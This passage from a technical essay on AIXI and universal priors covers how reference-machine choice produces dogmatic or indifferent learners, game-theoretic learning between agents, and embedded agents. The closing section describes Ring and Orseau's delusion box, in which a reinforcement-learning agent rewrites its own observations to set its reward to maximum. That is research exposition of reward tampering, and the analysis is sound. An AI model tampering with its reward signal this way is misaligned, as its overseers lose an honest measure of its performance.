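The examples so far took the probability that a visitor is good as given. AIXI derives this probability from program lengths, which depend on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. Two copies of AIXI with different reference machines can therefore start with very different probabilities that the same visitor is good.

### Ten bits against the good visitor

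An environment's complexity can differ between two machines by at most $c$ bits, where $c$ is the length of the longer of the two programs that translate between them. This result is called the invariance theorem. But complexity appears as an exponent in the weights, so even a modest $c$ can change them a lot. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate that if the weights on each machine add up to 1, an environment's weight can differ between the two machines by a factor of up to $4^c$, which is about a million when $c = 10$.

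On a single machine, a routine that swaps the two visitors' effects on reward turns a program for the hypothesis "red is good" into a program for "blue is good", and vice versa. If the routine is $c$ bits long, the two shortest programs differ in length by at most $c$ bits, so the prior odds are at most $2^c$ to 1 in either direction.

The size of the difference depends on the choice of universal machine. In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen consider an environment and its mirror image, in which every reward has the opposite sign. They prove that for any two different lengths, there is a universal machine on which the environment has the first length and its mirror image the second. If the visitors leave the only rewards in the house, and these are +1 and −1, then reversing every reward swaps the visitors' effects.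 So there is a machine on which "blue is good" takes 1 bit and "red is good" takes 11.

A learner with this machine starts with odds of $2^{10} = 1024$ to 1 on "blue is good". Suppose red is in fact the good one, and the true sign shows 80% of the time, so that each meeting multiplies the odds by 4 in one direction or the other. Since $1024 = 4^5$, a surplus of five favourable meetings brings the odds back to even. The surplus grows by $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ per meeting on average, so this takes

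$$\frac{5}{0.6} \approx 8.3$$

meetings on average. Much larger handicaps don't take very much longer to overcome:

| Handicap in bits | Prior odds against the truth | Surplus needed | Average number of meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | 10 | 17 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ to 1 | 50 | 83 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{301}$ to 1 | 500 | 833 |

If the true sign shows only 51% of the time, even the ten-bit handicap takes about 8,700 meetings.

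*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) reports the usual defence of universal priors, that different machines' predictions differ at first but converge as data accumulate. The table illustrates this, but the defence only works if we choose the machine before we see the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that switching machines can change the probability of any data sequence by any factor. After a thousand meetings, the learner has typically collected about 1,200 bits of evidence for the right visitor. A machine that gives that visitor a 2,000-bit handicap would still make the learner favour the wrong one.

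### When no evidence arrives

If nothing the learner receives helps distinguish the two hypotheses, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1. In the reshuffled house, a learner may remain almost certain that Ann is the good visitor and Ben the bad one. This does no harm, because both hypotheses predict the same rewards for every policy.

The bias does more harm if it stops the learner from collecting available evidence. In the earlier example of a single noiseless visitor, where a bad meeting causes a one-time loss of 1, a trial is worthwhile if the odds that the visitor is good exceed $1-\gamma$. A handicap of $c$ bits makes these odds $2^{-c}$, so four bits are enough to keep a learner with $\gamma = 0.9$ in the hallway forever. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes seven bits, and at $\gamma = 0.999$ ten.

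A learner that only makes predictions doesn't have this problem, because its beliefs don't affect the data it receives. Changing its universal Turing machine adds at most a constant number of errors. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show that no such invariance theorem holds for AIXI by constructing two universal priors that make it behave very badly.

### The indifference prior

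The first prior is for a learner with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 for "follow red" and 1 for "follow blue". Leike and Hutter take an ordinary universal machine $U$ and define a new one, $U'$, whose programs all begin with $m$ extra bits $s_{1:m}$:

$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \text{ xor } s_{1:t})$$

The operation xor reverses an action if the corresponding extra bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0. The rest of the program, $p$, then runs on the resulting actions. For every program that leaves the action at step 37 unchanged, there is another of the same length that reverses it and is otherwise identical. AIXI therefore expects to reach each visitor with probability 1/2, whether it chooses "follow red" or "follow blue". Its actions don't affect the percepts it predicts, so every policy is optimal and its behaviour depends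 entirely on how it breaks ties.

Experience doesn't help, because every step has its own extra bit. After 99 meetings the learner may well have found out that the red hat goes with good rewards, but it still won't expect "follow red" to be the better choice at the hundredth. To the learner, its own actions are much like the visitors in the reshuffled house, with a new coin toss each time, even though the actual house has no coin.

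The limit on surprising percepts from the last section doesn't rule this out. $U'$ has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, so a learner that lives for 100 steps can be surprised at every one without exceeding the limit. The proof no longer applies if a learner with a longer lifetime uses the same machine.

### The dogmatic prior

The second prior needs no limit on the learner's lifetime. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that gives the same percepts as $\xi$, with the same probabilities, as long as the learner follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 for ever, which is the worst possible on a scale from 0 to 1. They then mix the two:

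$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. While the learner follows $\pi$, the two parts predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. The learner gives $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for ever. If it deviates, it can expect at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 < \varepsilon$$

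So as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from following $\pi$, it never does anything else.

Let $\pi$ be "always follow blue", let $\varepsilon$ be 1/1000, and suppose blue is the bad visitor in the noisy house. On the scale from 0 to 1, following blue gives an average reward of 0.2, staying in the hallway gives 0.5 and following red gives 0.8. The learner comes to expect about 0.2 per step from blue, which is correct, but at most 0.001 from red, so it keeps following blue even though this lowers its reward. A single step towards red would probably refute $\nu$, since $\nu$ predicts a reward of exactly 0, but the learner never takes this step. It would stop following blue only if the reward it expected from blue fell to about 0.001.

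The prior that does this isn't extreme in terms of program length. Leike and Hutter estimate that a program written for the ordinary machine needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, which is 10 bits when $\varepsilon = 1/1000$. In the first example, about eight meetings cancelled the same handicap.

For any computable policy, even a bad one, some universal prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, this is also true of incomputable policies, and AIXI then copies the policy exactly. In a prediction task, AIXI can end up getting only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. When choosing between slot machines, it can stay with any machine that sometimes pays.

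The Legg-Hutter measure has the same weakness because it uses the same weights. In the locked room, the learner follows one visitor once and then receives either 1 or 0 at every step. Some reference machine gives 99.9% of the weight to the version in which red is good. With that machine, every policy that starts by following red scores above 0.999 and every policy that starts with blue scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. With another machine, a policy that does nothing gets close to the highest possible intelligence score.

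AIXI is also guaranteed to be Pareto optimal whatever the weights, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, since for each policy there are environments that reward it and punish other policies.

### Are these machines too contrived to matter?

Nobody would choose either machine by accident. The indifference machine has no short programs and has to match the learner's lifetime, and the dogmatic machine contains the policy it protects. Leike and Hutter agree that we should consider both unnatural, but it is difficult to say what makes a machine natural.

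One proposal is to accept a machine only if short programs can translate between it and some standard machine, in both directions. But somebody then has to choose the standard machine, and the rule may not even exclude the dogmatic machine. Translating to the dogmatic machine takes about ten bits when $\varepsilon = 1/1000$. Translating from it takes little more than the standard machine plus a description of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, and the description of $\pi$ is very short for a policy like "always follow blue".

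In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to settle the choice of machine using only the machines themselves. He gave each one a probability based on how easily others can simulate it, and looked for a set of probabilities that would stay the same when the process was repeated, but no such set exists. Another idea is to average over all the machines, but Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that this yields exactly the same class of priors as before. Averaging requires choosing weights for the machines, and this choice is as free as the original choice of machine.

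Other writers are more optimistic. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine, so that a message's complexity is the physical volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people could agree on a minimal machine, after which the exact choice would matter little. Such a convention would probably exclude the indifference machine. But it could still leave small constants, and the impatient learner in the hallway needed a handicap of only four bits.

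For this reason I don't think the objection succeeds in the case of the visitors.

 A dogmatic prior takes deliberate construction, but a difference of a few bits between two similar programs can arise on any machine.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the field usually deals with the problem by relying only on theorems that hold for every universal machine. These theorems show that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but not that it will end up following the good visitor. The main exception in Leike and Hutter's paper is a narrower class of environments, in which the learner sees the full current state and can always get from any state to any other. If the learner also becomes more and more patient, the Bayesian policy eventually does as well as possible in these environments. The class contains no inescapable disasters, so no prior over it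 can lead the learner to expect one.

### Treating reward and punishment alike

Leike and Hutter asked what other properties a good reference machine should have. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, offer one answer. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and define the dual of an environment $\mu$, which is the mirror image described above:

$$\bar\mu(o, r \mid h) = \mu(o, -r \mid \bar h)$$

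Here $\bar h$ is the history $h$ with the sign of every reward reversed. A machine is symmetric if an environment and its dual always have the same complexity:

$$K(\mu) = K(\bar\mu) \quad\text{for every computable } \mu$$

Any universal machine can be made symmetric with one extra bit. Every program on the new machine begins with the keyword POS or NEG. After POS, the rest of the program runs as usual. After NEG, the machine reverses the rewards in the history before the program reads them, and reverses the reward the program outputs. Changing the keyword therefore turns a program for any environment into an equally long program for its dual.

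An agent has a dual too, which acts as the agent would if every reward so far had the opposite sign. Alexander and Hutter prove that on a symmetric machine an agent and its dual have opposite scores on the Legg-Hutter measure:

$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = -\Upsilon(\pi)$$

The measure here covers only environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. The proof pairs each environment with its dual, which has equal weight. The agent $\pi$ earns in one environment exactly what $\bar\pi$ loses in the other, so the two agents have opposite scores. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score must be 0. For example, a learner that always follows the red hat gains in some houses exactly what it loses in their duals. In Λ each environment is balanced by itself, but here an environment can favour such a learner as long as its dual offsets the advantage.

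Even a slight asymmetry changes the result. Alexander and Pedersen consider an environment that gives a reward $\alpha$ at the start and 0 afterwards, whatever the agent does. On a machine where this environment takes 1 bit, its dual takes 2 bits, and everything else is symmetric, every agent that ignores rewards scores

$$\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\right)\alpha = \frac{\alpha}{4}$$

If the machine is symmetric and a learner in the hallway has received only zero rewards, its history looks the same with all the signs reversed, so each environment still has the same weight as its dual. Whatever the learner does next, it considers a reward of −1 exactly as likely as +1, so the machine can't make it expect a loss from its first step towards a visitor.

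This protection disappears if the hallway gives even a small positive reward. Take the environment "the hallway gives 0.1 and approaching red is disastrous". In its dual, the hallway gives −0.1, so the first reward rules out the dual. The learner should instead compare the first environment with "the hallway gives 0.1 and approaching red is wonderful". A symmetric machine can give these two environments very different weights, so it can still be dogmatic.

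### Exchanging the visitors

The same limitation applies to the two visitors. Alexander and Hutter's condition concerns reversing all the rewards in an environment, but the question of which visitor is good concerns only the visitors' rewards. The two coincide in a house with no rewards except the visitors' +1 and −1. They come apart if the visitors' effects differ in size, or if the house contains another source of reward, such as a warm kitchen:

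| Environment | Following red | Following blue | Warm kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| All rewards reversed | −1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Visitors exchanged | −0.5 | +1 | +0.2 |

Alexander and Hutter's condition gives the first two environments equal weight. A machine makes each visitor equally likely to be the good one only if it gives equal weight to the first and third environments. This requires a different symmetry, in which an environment's complexity stays the same if we swap the two hats wherever they appear. They appear in the observations, and also in the actions if "follow red" and "follow blue" are separate actions.

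Alexander and Hutter come close to this in an exercise. They ask the reader to prove that any machine can be modified so that rearranging the actions never changes an environment's complexity, and then to prove a similar result for observations. The example of the visitors requires both rearrangements at once, and the keyword trick works for this too. Each program could begin with SAME or SWAP, and after SWAP the machine would exchange the hats in the program's input and output.

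On such a machine, the odds between "red is good" and "blue is good" start at exactly 1 to 1 and stay there if the learner can't observe any difference between the visitors. But these odds aren't enough to make a visitor worth following, because the machine may give much more weight to houses in which both visitors are bad.

### Can a prior have too little bias?

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already argued that the Legg-Hutter measure needs some constraint on the reference machine. He showed that for any environment $\mu$ and any small $\varepsilon$, there is a universal machine on which every agent's score satisfies

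$$\tfrac12 V^{\pi}_{\mu} \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac12 V^{\pi}_{\mu} + \varepsilon$$

On this machine, the one-bit program "1" computes $\mu$. Programs for all other environments must begin with a long row of zeros, so those environments together have a weight below $\varepsilon$. If $\mu$ is the house in which red is good, an agent's score on the measure depends almost entirely on whether it follows red.

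Hibbard shows that giving every environment the same weight also fails, at least for a finite version of the measure. His environments are machines with a fixed number of internal states, and they never return to an earlier state. If all of them have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over all problems.

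For any state and action, each environment that gives +1 there has a counterpart that gives −1 there and is otherwise identical. The agent has never been in this state before, so its history up to that point is the same in both environments. Past rewards therefore contain no information about the next one, and eight good rewards in a row behind the red hat would not help the agent predict the ninth. Hibbard defends the assumption that states never repeat by appealing to the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that the physical universe doesn't return to an earlier state.

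A learner therefore can't learn from experience unless its prior favours some environments. Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops a handful of very short programs from dominating the score. Numerical variables help because short programs that use them tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, as the physical world often does.

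In such a language, swapping the two visitors may only require swapping two constants, which leaves the program's length unchanged. Making a single visitor harmful instead of helpful may require an extra minus sign. That character takes 8 bits in a standard text encoding, so if no shorter program works, the learner starts with odds of 256 to 1 that the visitor is helpful.

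## What if two agents act alike only so far?

The visitors in the house had fixed characters and did not respond to how the learner treated them, but many agents do. Two agents that do may have behaved identically until now only because the learner has never done what would make them behave differently.

### The price of one betrayal

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Meulemans and colleagues use these rewards for the learner, and the partner's are the mirror image:

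| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the partner does, the learner gets one point more by defecting. But if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. When the same two players meet repeatedly, defecting in one round may also lead the partner to defect later.

Suppose a learner has one of two possible partners. The easygoing partner always cooperates. The unforgiving partner cooperates until the learner defects, then defects in every round after that. A learner that keeps cooperating sees the same moves and gets 2 points a round from either partner, so its odds on which one it has never change.

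One defection is enough to tell them apart, though only a round later. In the round of the defection both partners still cooperate, and the learner gets 3. In the next round the easygoing partner cooperates again and the unforgiving one doesn't. The learner should defect in that round too, before it knows the answer, because the easygoing partner won't mind and the unforgiving one is past placating. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted totals are:

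| | Easygoing partner | Unforgiving partner |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | 20 | 20 |
| Defect from now on | 30 | 12 |

The betrayal gains 10 points or loses 8, so it is worthwhile if the odds that the partner is easygoing are better than 8 to 10. For any discount factor $\gamma$ of at least 1/2, the same calculation gives the condition

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > 2\gamma - 1$$

where $p$ is the probability that the partner is easygoing. (Below 1/2, the learner is so impatient that it gains by betraying either partner.) As with the irreversible bad meeting in the house, patience doesn't make the experiment more attractive. A patient learner has more to gain from an easygoing partner, but it also suffers more from a punishment that never ends.

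The right-hand side is always less than 1, so a learner with even odds will defect. AIXI's odds depend on the lengths of the partners' programs. The easygoing partner's program needs no memory, so it is probably shorter on many reference machines, and an AIXI that considered only these two partners would then defect in the first round. On a machine where the unforgiving partner's program is one bit shorter, the odds are 1 to 2, and a learner with $\gamma = 0.9$ cooperates forever. If its partner is easygoing, it gives up a point in every round and never learns that its partner is easygoing.

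A universal learner also has to consider many other partners. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. If the learner defects once and then returns to cooperating, it gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in the next round. The discount reduces that loss to 1.8, so the net loss is only 0.8 points. But until the learner first defects, tit-for-tat has the same record as the other two.

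### Players who learn to predict each other

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players can learn to predict one another in a repeated game. As Meulemans and colleagues summarise the result, each player knows its own rewards, sees every move, and plays the best strategy given its beliefs about the others. Its starting beliefs must also give some positive weight to the way the game will actually go. Then for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the probability each player assigns to any event in the rest of the game, however distant, differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$.

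Kalai and Lehrer also showed that the play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own. This result is about the players' moves and doesn't imply that they have understood each other's strategies.

Suppose a learner always cooperates with an easygoing partner because it believes the partner is unforgiving, and the partner believes the same of the learner. Their strategies aren't a Nash equilibrium, since the learner could gain by defecting. But two unforgiving players would make exactly the same moves, and their strategies are a Nash equilibrium at $\gamma = 0.9$. So the theorem holds even though the learner is wrong about its partner.

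Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, also in 1993, called this kind of situation a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, which agree with everything it observes but may be wrong about what would follow an action that nobody takes. The learner avoids defecting because it believes it could be punished, so it never discovers that no punishment would come.

In a repeated game with known rewards, any pattern of play these mistakes produce could also come from a Nash equilibrium. AIXI, however, has to learn the rewards too and may see only part of what the others do. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1995 that this guarantee no longer holds under such conditions. Meulemans and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. For any environment and any deterministic policies, however foolish, there are beliefs that make each policy look best to the agent following it and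 that experience never contradicts.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in the game of matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins a point if the sides match, the second if they differ. Suppose the first repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the second always shows heads. The first then wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third. Either could win every round, the first by always showing heads and the second by showing the opposite of whatever comes next in the first player's sequence. But if both have dogmatic priors of the kind described in the last section, each expects disaster from any change, so both keep playing badly even though they predict the game correctly.

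### A partner as powerful as the learner

The positive weight that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires is the grain of truth from the first section. It is harder to arrange than it sounds because the other agents also learn, and their behaviour depends on their own beliefs.

Leike and colleagues begin with a small case in which players have a grain of truth about each other. Each player considers only partners who cooperate until some round $t$, or until the other player defects, and then always defect. Setting $t = 0$ gives a partner who always defects, and an infinite $t$ gives the unforgiving partner. A Bayesian player cooperates until it thinks its partner is likely enough to defect soon, and then defects for good. This plan is itself one of those it considers, so two such players each treat the other's actual plan as possible. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

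If we add tit-for-tat to the list, the best plan is no longer on it. We could add that plan as well, but the partner would then have to take it into account. That would change the partner's best plan, and the new one might not be on the list either. To stop the regress, we need a list that already contains the best plans of players who use it.

AIXI's own list has the same gap, because a second AIXI is incomputable and so isn't on it. The reflective oracle closes this gap. A program can query it about whether some program $T$, which may itself query the oracle, prints 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random. Its answer is also partly unconstrained if $T$ might run forever without printing anything.

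The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer would be false if the oracle always gave it. If the oracle instead tosses a fair coin, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer randomly.

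An agent can use the oracle to choose the best action. Let $V(C)$ and $V(D)$ be the values of cooperating and defecting, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent needs a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(C) - V(D) + 1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. If cooperating is worth 0.7 and defecting 0.5, the probability is 0.6, the answer is yes, and the agent cooperates. If the two are worth the same, the oracle may pick either, which does no harm. The agent is now a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the same class as the environments it considers. A version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all the programs with access to the oracle therefore has a grain of truth about others of its kind. Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so a procedure that keeps revising its answers can approximate it. It is weaker than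 an oracle that tells which programs eventually stop, because the random answers hide that information.

With this class of hypotheses, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to universal Bayesian players in a known repeated game. In an unknown game its conclusion can still fail, as in the matching pennies example, where both players have a grain of truth. Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis, does better. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players use it, then for any $\varepsilon$ the probability that a given player is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response to the others tends to 1. Wyeth and colleagues give limit-computable strategies with this property for every computable game, even if the players don't know which game they are in.

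Two Thompson samplers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may not learn to cooperate, because permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium. Leike notes that the outcome depends on their priors and on chance. Each player may also never learn how the other would respond to actions it has stopped trying.

A learner can play a best response from its current position and still do worse than it could have done. For example, a Thompson sampler facing the unforgiving partner keeps the same odds as long as it cooperates, so sooner or later it draws the hypothesis that the partner is easygoing, and defects. The partner then defects forever. The learner has now told the two partners apart, but it loses 8 points if $\gamma = 0.9$, and from then on it gets 1 point a round instead of 2. It still counts as optimal, like the learner in the locked room.

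### Playing against a copy

The partner could also be running the learner's own program. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and knows that it is doing so. AIXI's framework treats the learner's action as an input from outside the environment. If the learner takes the partner's move as fixed, defecting gains it a point whatever that move is, so both copies defect and get 1 point each. But two copies of a deterministic program in the same situation always make the same move, so the only possible results are 2 points each if they cooperate or 1 point each if they defect.

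The embedded universal agents of Meulemans and colleagues reason in the second way. Their hypotheses are whole universes, and each universe $\lambda$ predicts the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. When the agent considers an action $a$, it first updates its beliefs as if it had observed itself taking it:

$$w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

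Here $h$ is the history and $\rho$ is the weighted average of all the universes. The agent then predicts its percepts from the universes that remain likely. Its own choice can therefore be evidence about what a similar agent is choosing at the same moment, although the choice has no influence on that agent.

Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Its rival, causal decision theory, counts only what an action causes. A causal theorist would object that the copy's move doesn't depend on the learner's choice, so defecting still gains a point. Meulemans and colleagues answer that this objection treats the choice as an outside intervention, which suits an agent that is separate from the world it predicts. An embedded agent's choice is an event in that world, and ignoring its connection with other events makes the agent's predictions worse. The two sides can agree about everything that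 will happen and still disagree about which choice is rational.

### How much belief in a copy is enough?

An agent usually can't be sure that its partner is a copy. Suppose it gives this a probability of $c$. Otherwise the partner is unrelated and cooperates with probability $q$. The expected rewards for one round are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2\big[c + (1-c)q\big] \qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2(1-c)q$$

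The difference is $2c - 1$, which doesn't depend on $q$, so an embedded agent cooperates if it thinks the partner is more likely than not to be a copy.

In the repeated game of Meulemans and colleagues, two embedded agents start with the same prior and break ties in the same way, but neither knows this. Each assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy and $1-\alpha$ to the other's strategy being an independent draw from a prior over strategies. The discount factor is 0, so each agent cares only about the current round and can't be cooperating for the sake of future rewards.

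If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, both begin by defecting. But they make the same move every time, and this would be a coincidence if they were unrelated. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn strategy defects $k$ times in a row against a partner who also defects. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

$$c = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

which exceeds 1/2 as soon as $\alpha > m_k/(1+m_k)$. From then on both agents cooperate for ever.

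To put numbers on this, suppose that a tenth of the weight belongs to strategies that always defect against a defector, and the rest behave like coin tosses, so $m_k = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 2^{-k}$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, cooperation requires $m_k$ to be below 0.25:

| Rounds of mutual defection | $m_k$ | Probability of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 |

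The agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. If $\alpha$ were 1/11 or less, they would defect forever, because $m_k$ never falls below 0.1.

After three rounds, a copy and a partner who always defects have the same record. The embedded agent finds out which it is facing by cooperating in the fourth round. A copy cooperates too, and the agent gets 2. The partner who always defects does so again, and the agent gets 0 instead of 1. The agent then knows that the partner isn't a copy and goes back to defecting, having lost one point. It runs this test because it expects to gain by cooperating, without any separate incentive to explore.

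Where should $\alpha$ come from? Meulemans and colleagues appeal to simplicity. To describe a universe with two identical agents we need the agent's program only once, so the description is about half as long as for two unrelated agents of the same complexity. They measure the connection between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ by comparing the weight of the universe that combines them with the weights that each has separately:

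$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

If an agent and its environment each take 300 bits to describe, but together take only 310 because they share most of their code, $S$ is roughly 290 bits. On every reference machine, a universal prior over universes provably contains such connections, with no upper limit to their strength.

This is a good reason to expect some belief in copies, but it doesn't determine $\alpha$ for a particular game. As in the last section, the choice of machine can change the weights of particular hypotheses, and here a small change could make the difference between permanent cooperation and permanent defection.

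An ordinary learner like AIXI can reach the same result in another way. Its hypotheses can include an environment that returns the learner's own move as the partner's. If this environment has initial weight $\alpha$ and the other hypotheses are the same independent strategies as before, the threshold for cooperation is also the same. The learner then falsely believes that its cooperation causes the partner's, but nothing it observes will contradict that belief. Meulemans and colleagues consider a large weight on the copying environment harder to justify than a large weight on identical agents. But a program that returns the latest move is very short, so AIXI may still give it considerable weight.

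### When one's own actions count as evidence

An embedded agent's odds can change even when the partners behave alike, because two universes may assign different probabilities to the agent's own actions. In earlier sections, the odds stayed constant because the learner's action probabilities were the same under both hypotheses and so cancelled.

Suppose the agent cooperates 90% of the time in a universe where its partner is unforgiving, and 50% of the time in one where its partner is easygoing. Each time the agent cooperates, the odds that the partner is unforgiving grow by a factor of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. After ten rounds of cooperation, they have grown by a factor of about 357, even though the partner has done nothing to show which kind it is.

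This reasoning may be sound. If agents who cooperate a lot tend to meet unforgiving partners, the agent's own habits are evidence about its partner. But this connection comes entirely from the prior, and if the prior has it backwards, the agent reaches the wrong conclusion. The convergence theorem for embedded agents doesn't prevent this, because it covers only predictions of what actually happens, and in both universes the partner keeps cooperating as long as the agent does.

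Dogmatic beliefs can also be worse in embedded agents. An ordinary learner may believe that defecting would cause a disaster, while an embedded agent may believe that its own defection would show that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave exploration by embedded agents for future work.

Such agents also need an oracle to have a grain of truth about one another. This can be the reflective oracle, extended to universes, or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the predictions of the agents' shared mixture. The inductor stays closer to Solomonoff's original method, because programs that run forever without output contribute nothing to its predictions. But it requires all agents to share one prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, though this number may grow over time. With either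 device, all the agents must consult the same oracle, so part of the agreement between their predictions is built in before they meet.

### Joint prediction without an oracle

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine what happens if an agent predicts its own actions without such help. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies the ordinary universal prior to the entire sequence of actions and percepts. Its hypotheses can be computed, or at least approximated from below, but its choices cannot, so its hypotheses do not include its own behaviour.

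Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment, in which the action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes, because the product of the probabilities it assigns to the actual rewards never falls below a fixed positive number. For joint AIXI, they prove that some sequence of actions makes this product shrink to zero. If joint AIXI took those actions, it would never become reliably confident that the reward equals the action, which a person would notice almost immediately.

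We can partly repair the failure. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities in a universal mixture add up to less than 1. If we rescale them at every step to add up to 1, the agent learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. The easygoing and unforgiving partners are both deterministic, so this version would learn to predict the moves they actually make against it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair also works for environments with chance events, but the question is open.

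The harmful sequence of actions in the proof is incomputable and constructed to make the predictor fail. Joint AIXI picks its actions to obtain reward and may never produce such a sequence, so nobody yet knows whether it would learn well in practice. The reflective version of AIXI avoids this problem because its hypotheses can describe its own choices.

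## Can an agent care about a difference it never observes?

The easygoing and unforgiving partners would react differently to a betrayal, so the learner could find out which one it had. In the bank account example, one visitor wears a red hat and the other a blue hat. One of them puts a dollar into the account whenever the learner follows it, and the other takes a dollar out. The learner can't find out which visitor makes the deposits, because it never sees the balance and no percept depends on who makes them.

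Red makes the deposits in environment $\nu_R$, and blue makes them in environment $\nu_B$. Every policy brings AIXI the same reward in both, so it has no reason to care which environment is the true one. If AIXI were offered the answer in exchange for a tenth of a point of reward, it would refuse, because knowing the answer couldn't help it get more reward.

The owner of the account would disagree. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) deals with problems where every step has a reward but a separate monitor determines what the learner sees of it. Such a problem is solvable if some policy is best under all the reward functions the learner can't tell apart. If the learner could read the balance on Sundays, it could try each hat once and then follow the better one. If the balance is always hidden, the problem is unsolvable because "always follow red" is best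 in $\nu_R$ and worst in $\nu_B$. It is even "hopeless" if the owner can't rule out any reward function, since every policy is then best under one of them.

A utility function $u(h)$ that scores the learner's entire history of actions and percepts could replace the reward signal. The learner could then prefer the red hat to the blue one, since it sees the hats. But it would prefer red whether red was making deposits or withdrawals. The two environments produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so each policy has the same expected utility in both.

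### The delusion box

A goal that depends only on what an agent sees has another weakness, which is that the agent may be able to control what it sees. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program $d_t$ for the box. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

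$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agent has to discover that it has a box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as sure of this as their argument requires. They compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different utility functions.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of its observation, and it programs the box to replace this reward with 1. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, so the agent uses the box once

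$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, this happens when $P$ passes 2/3.

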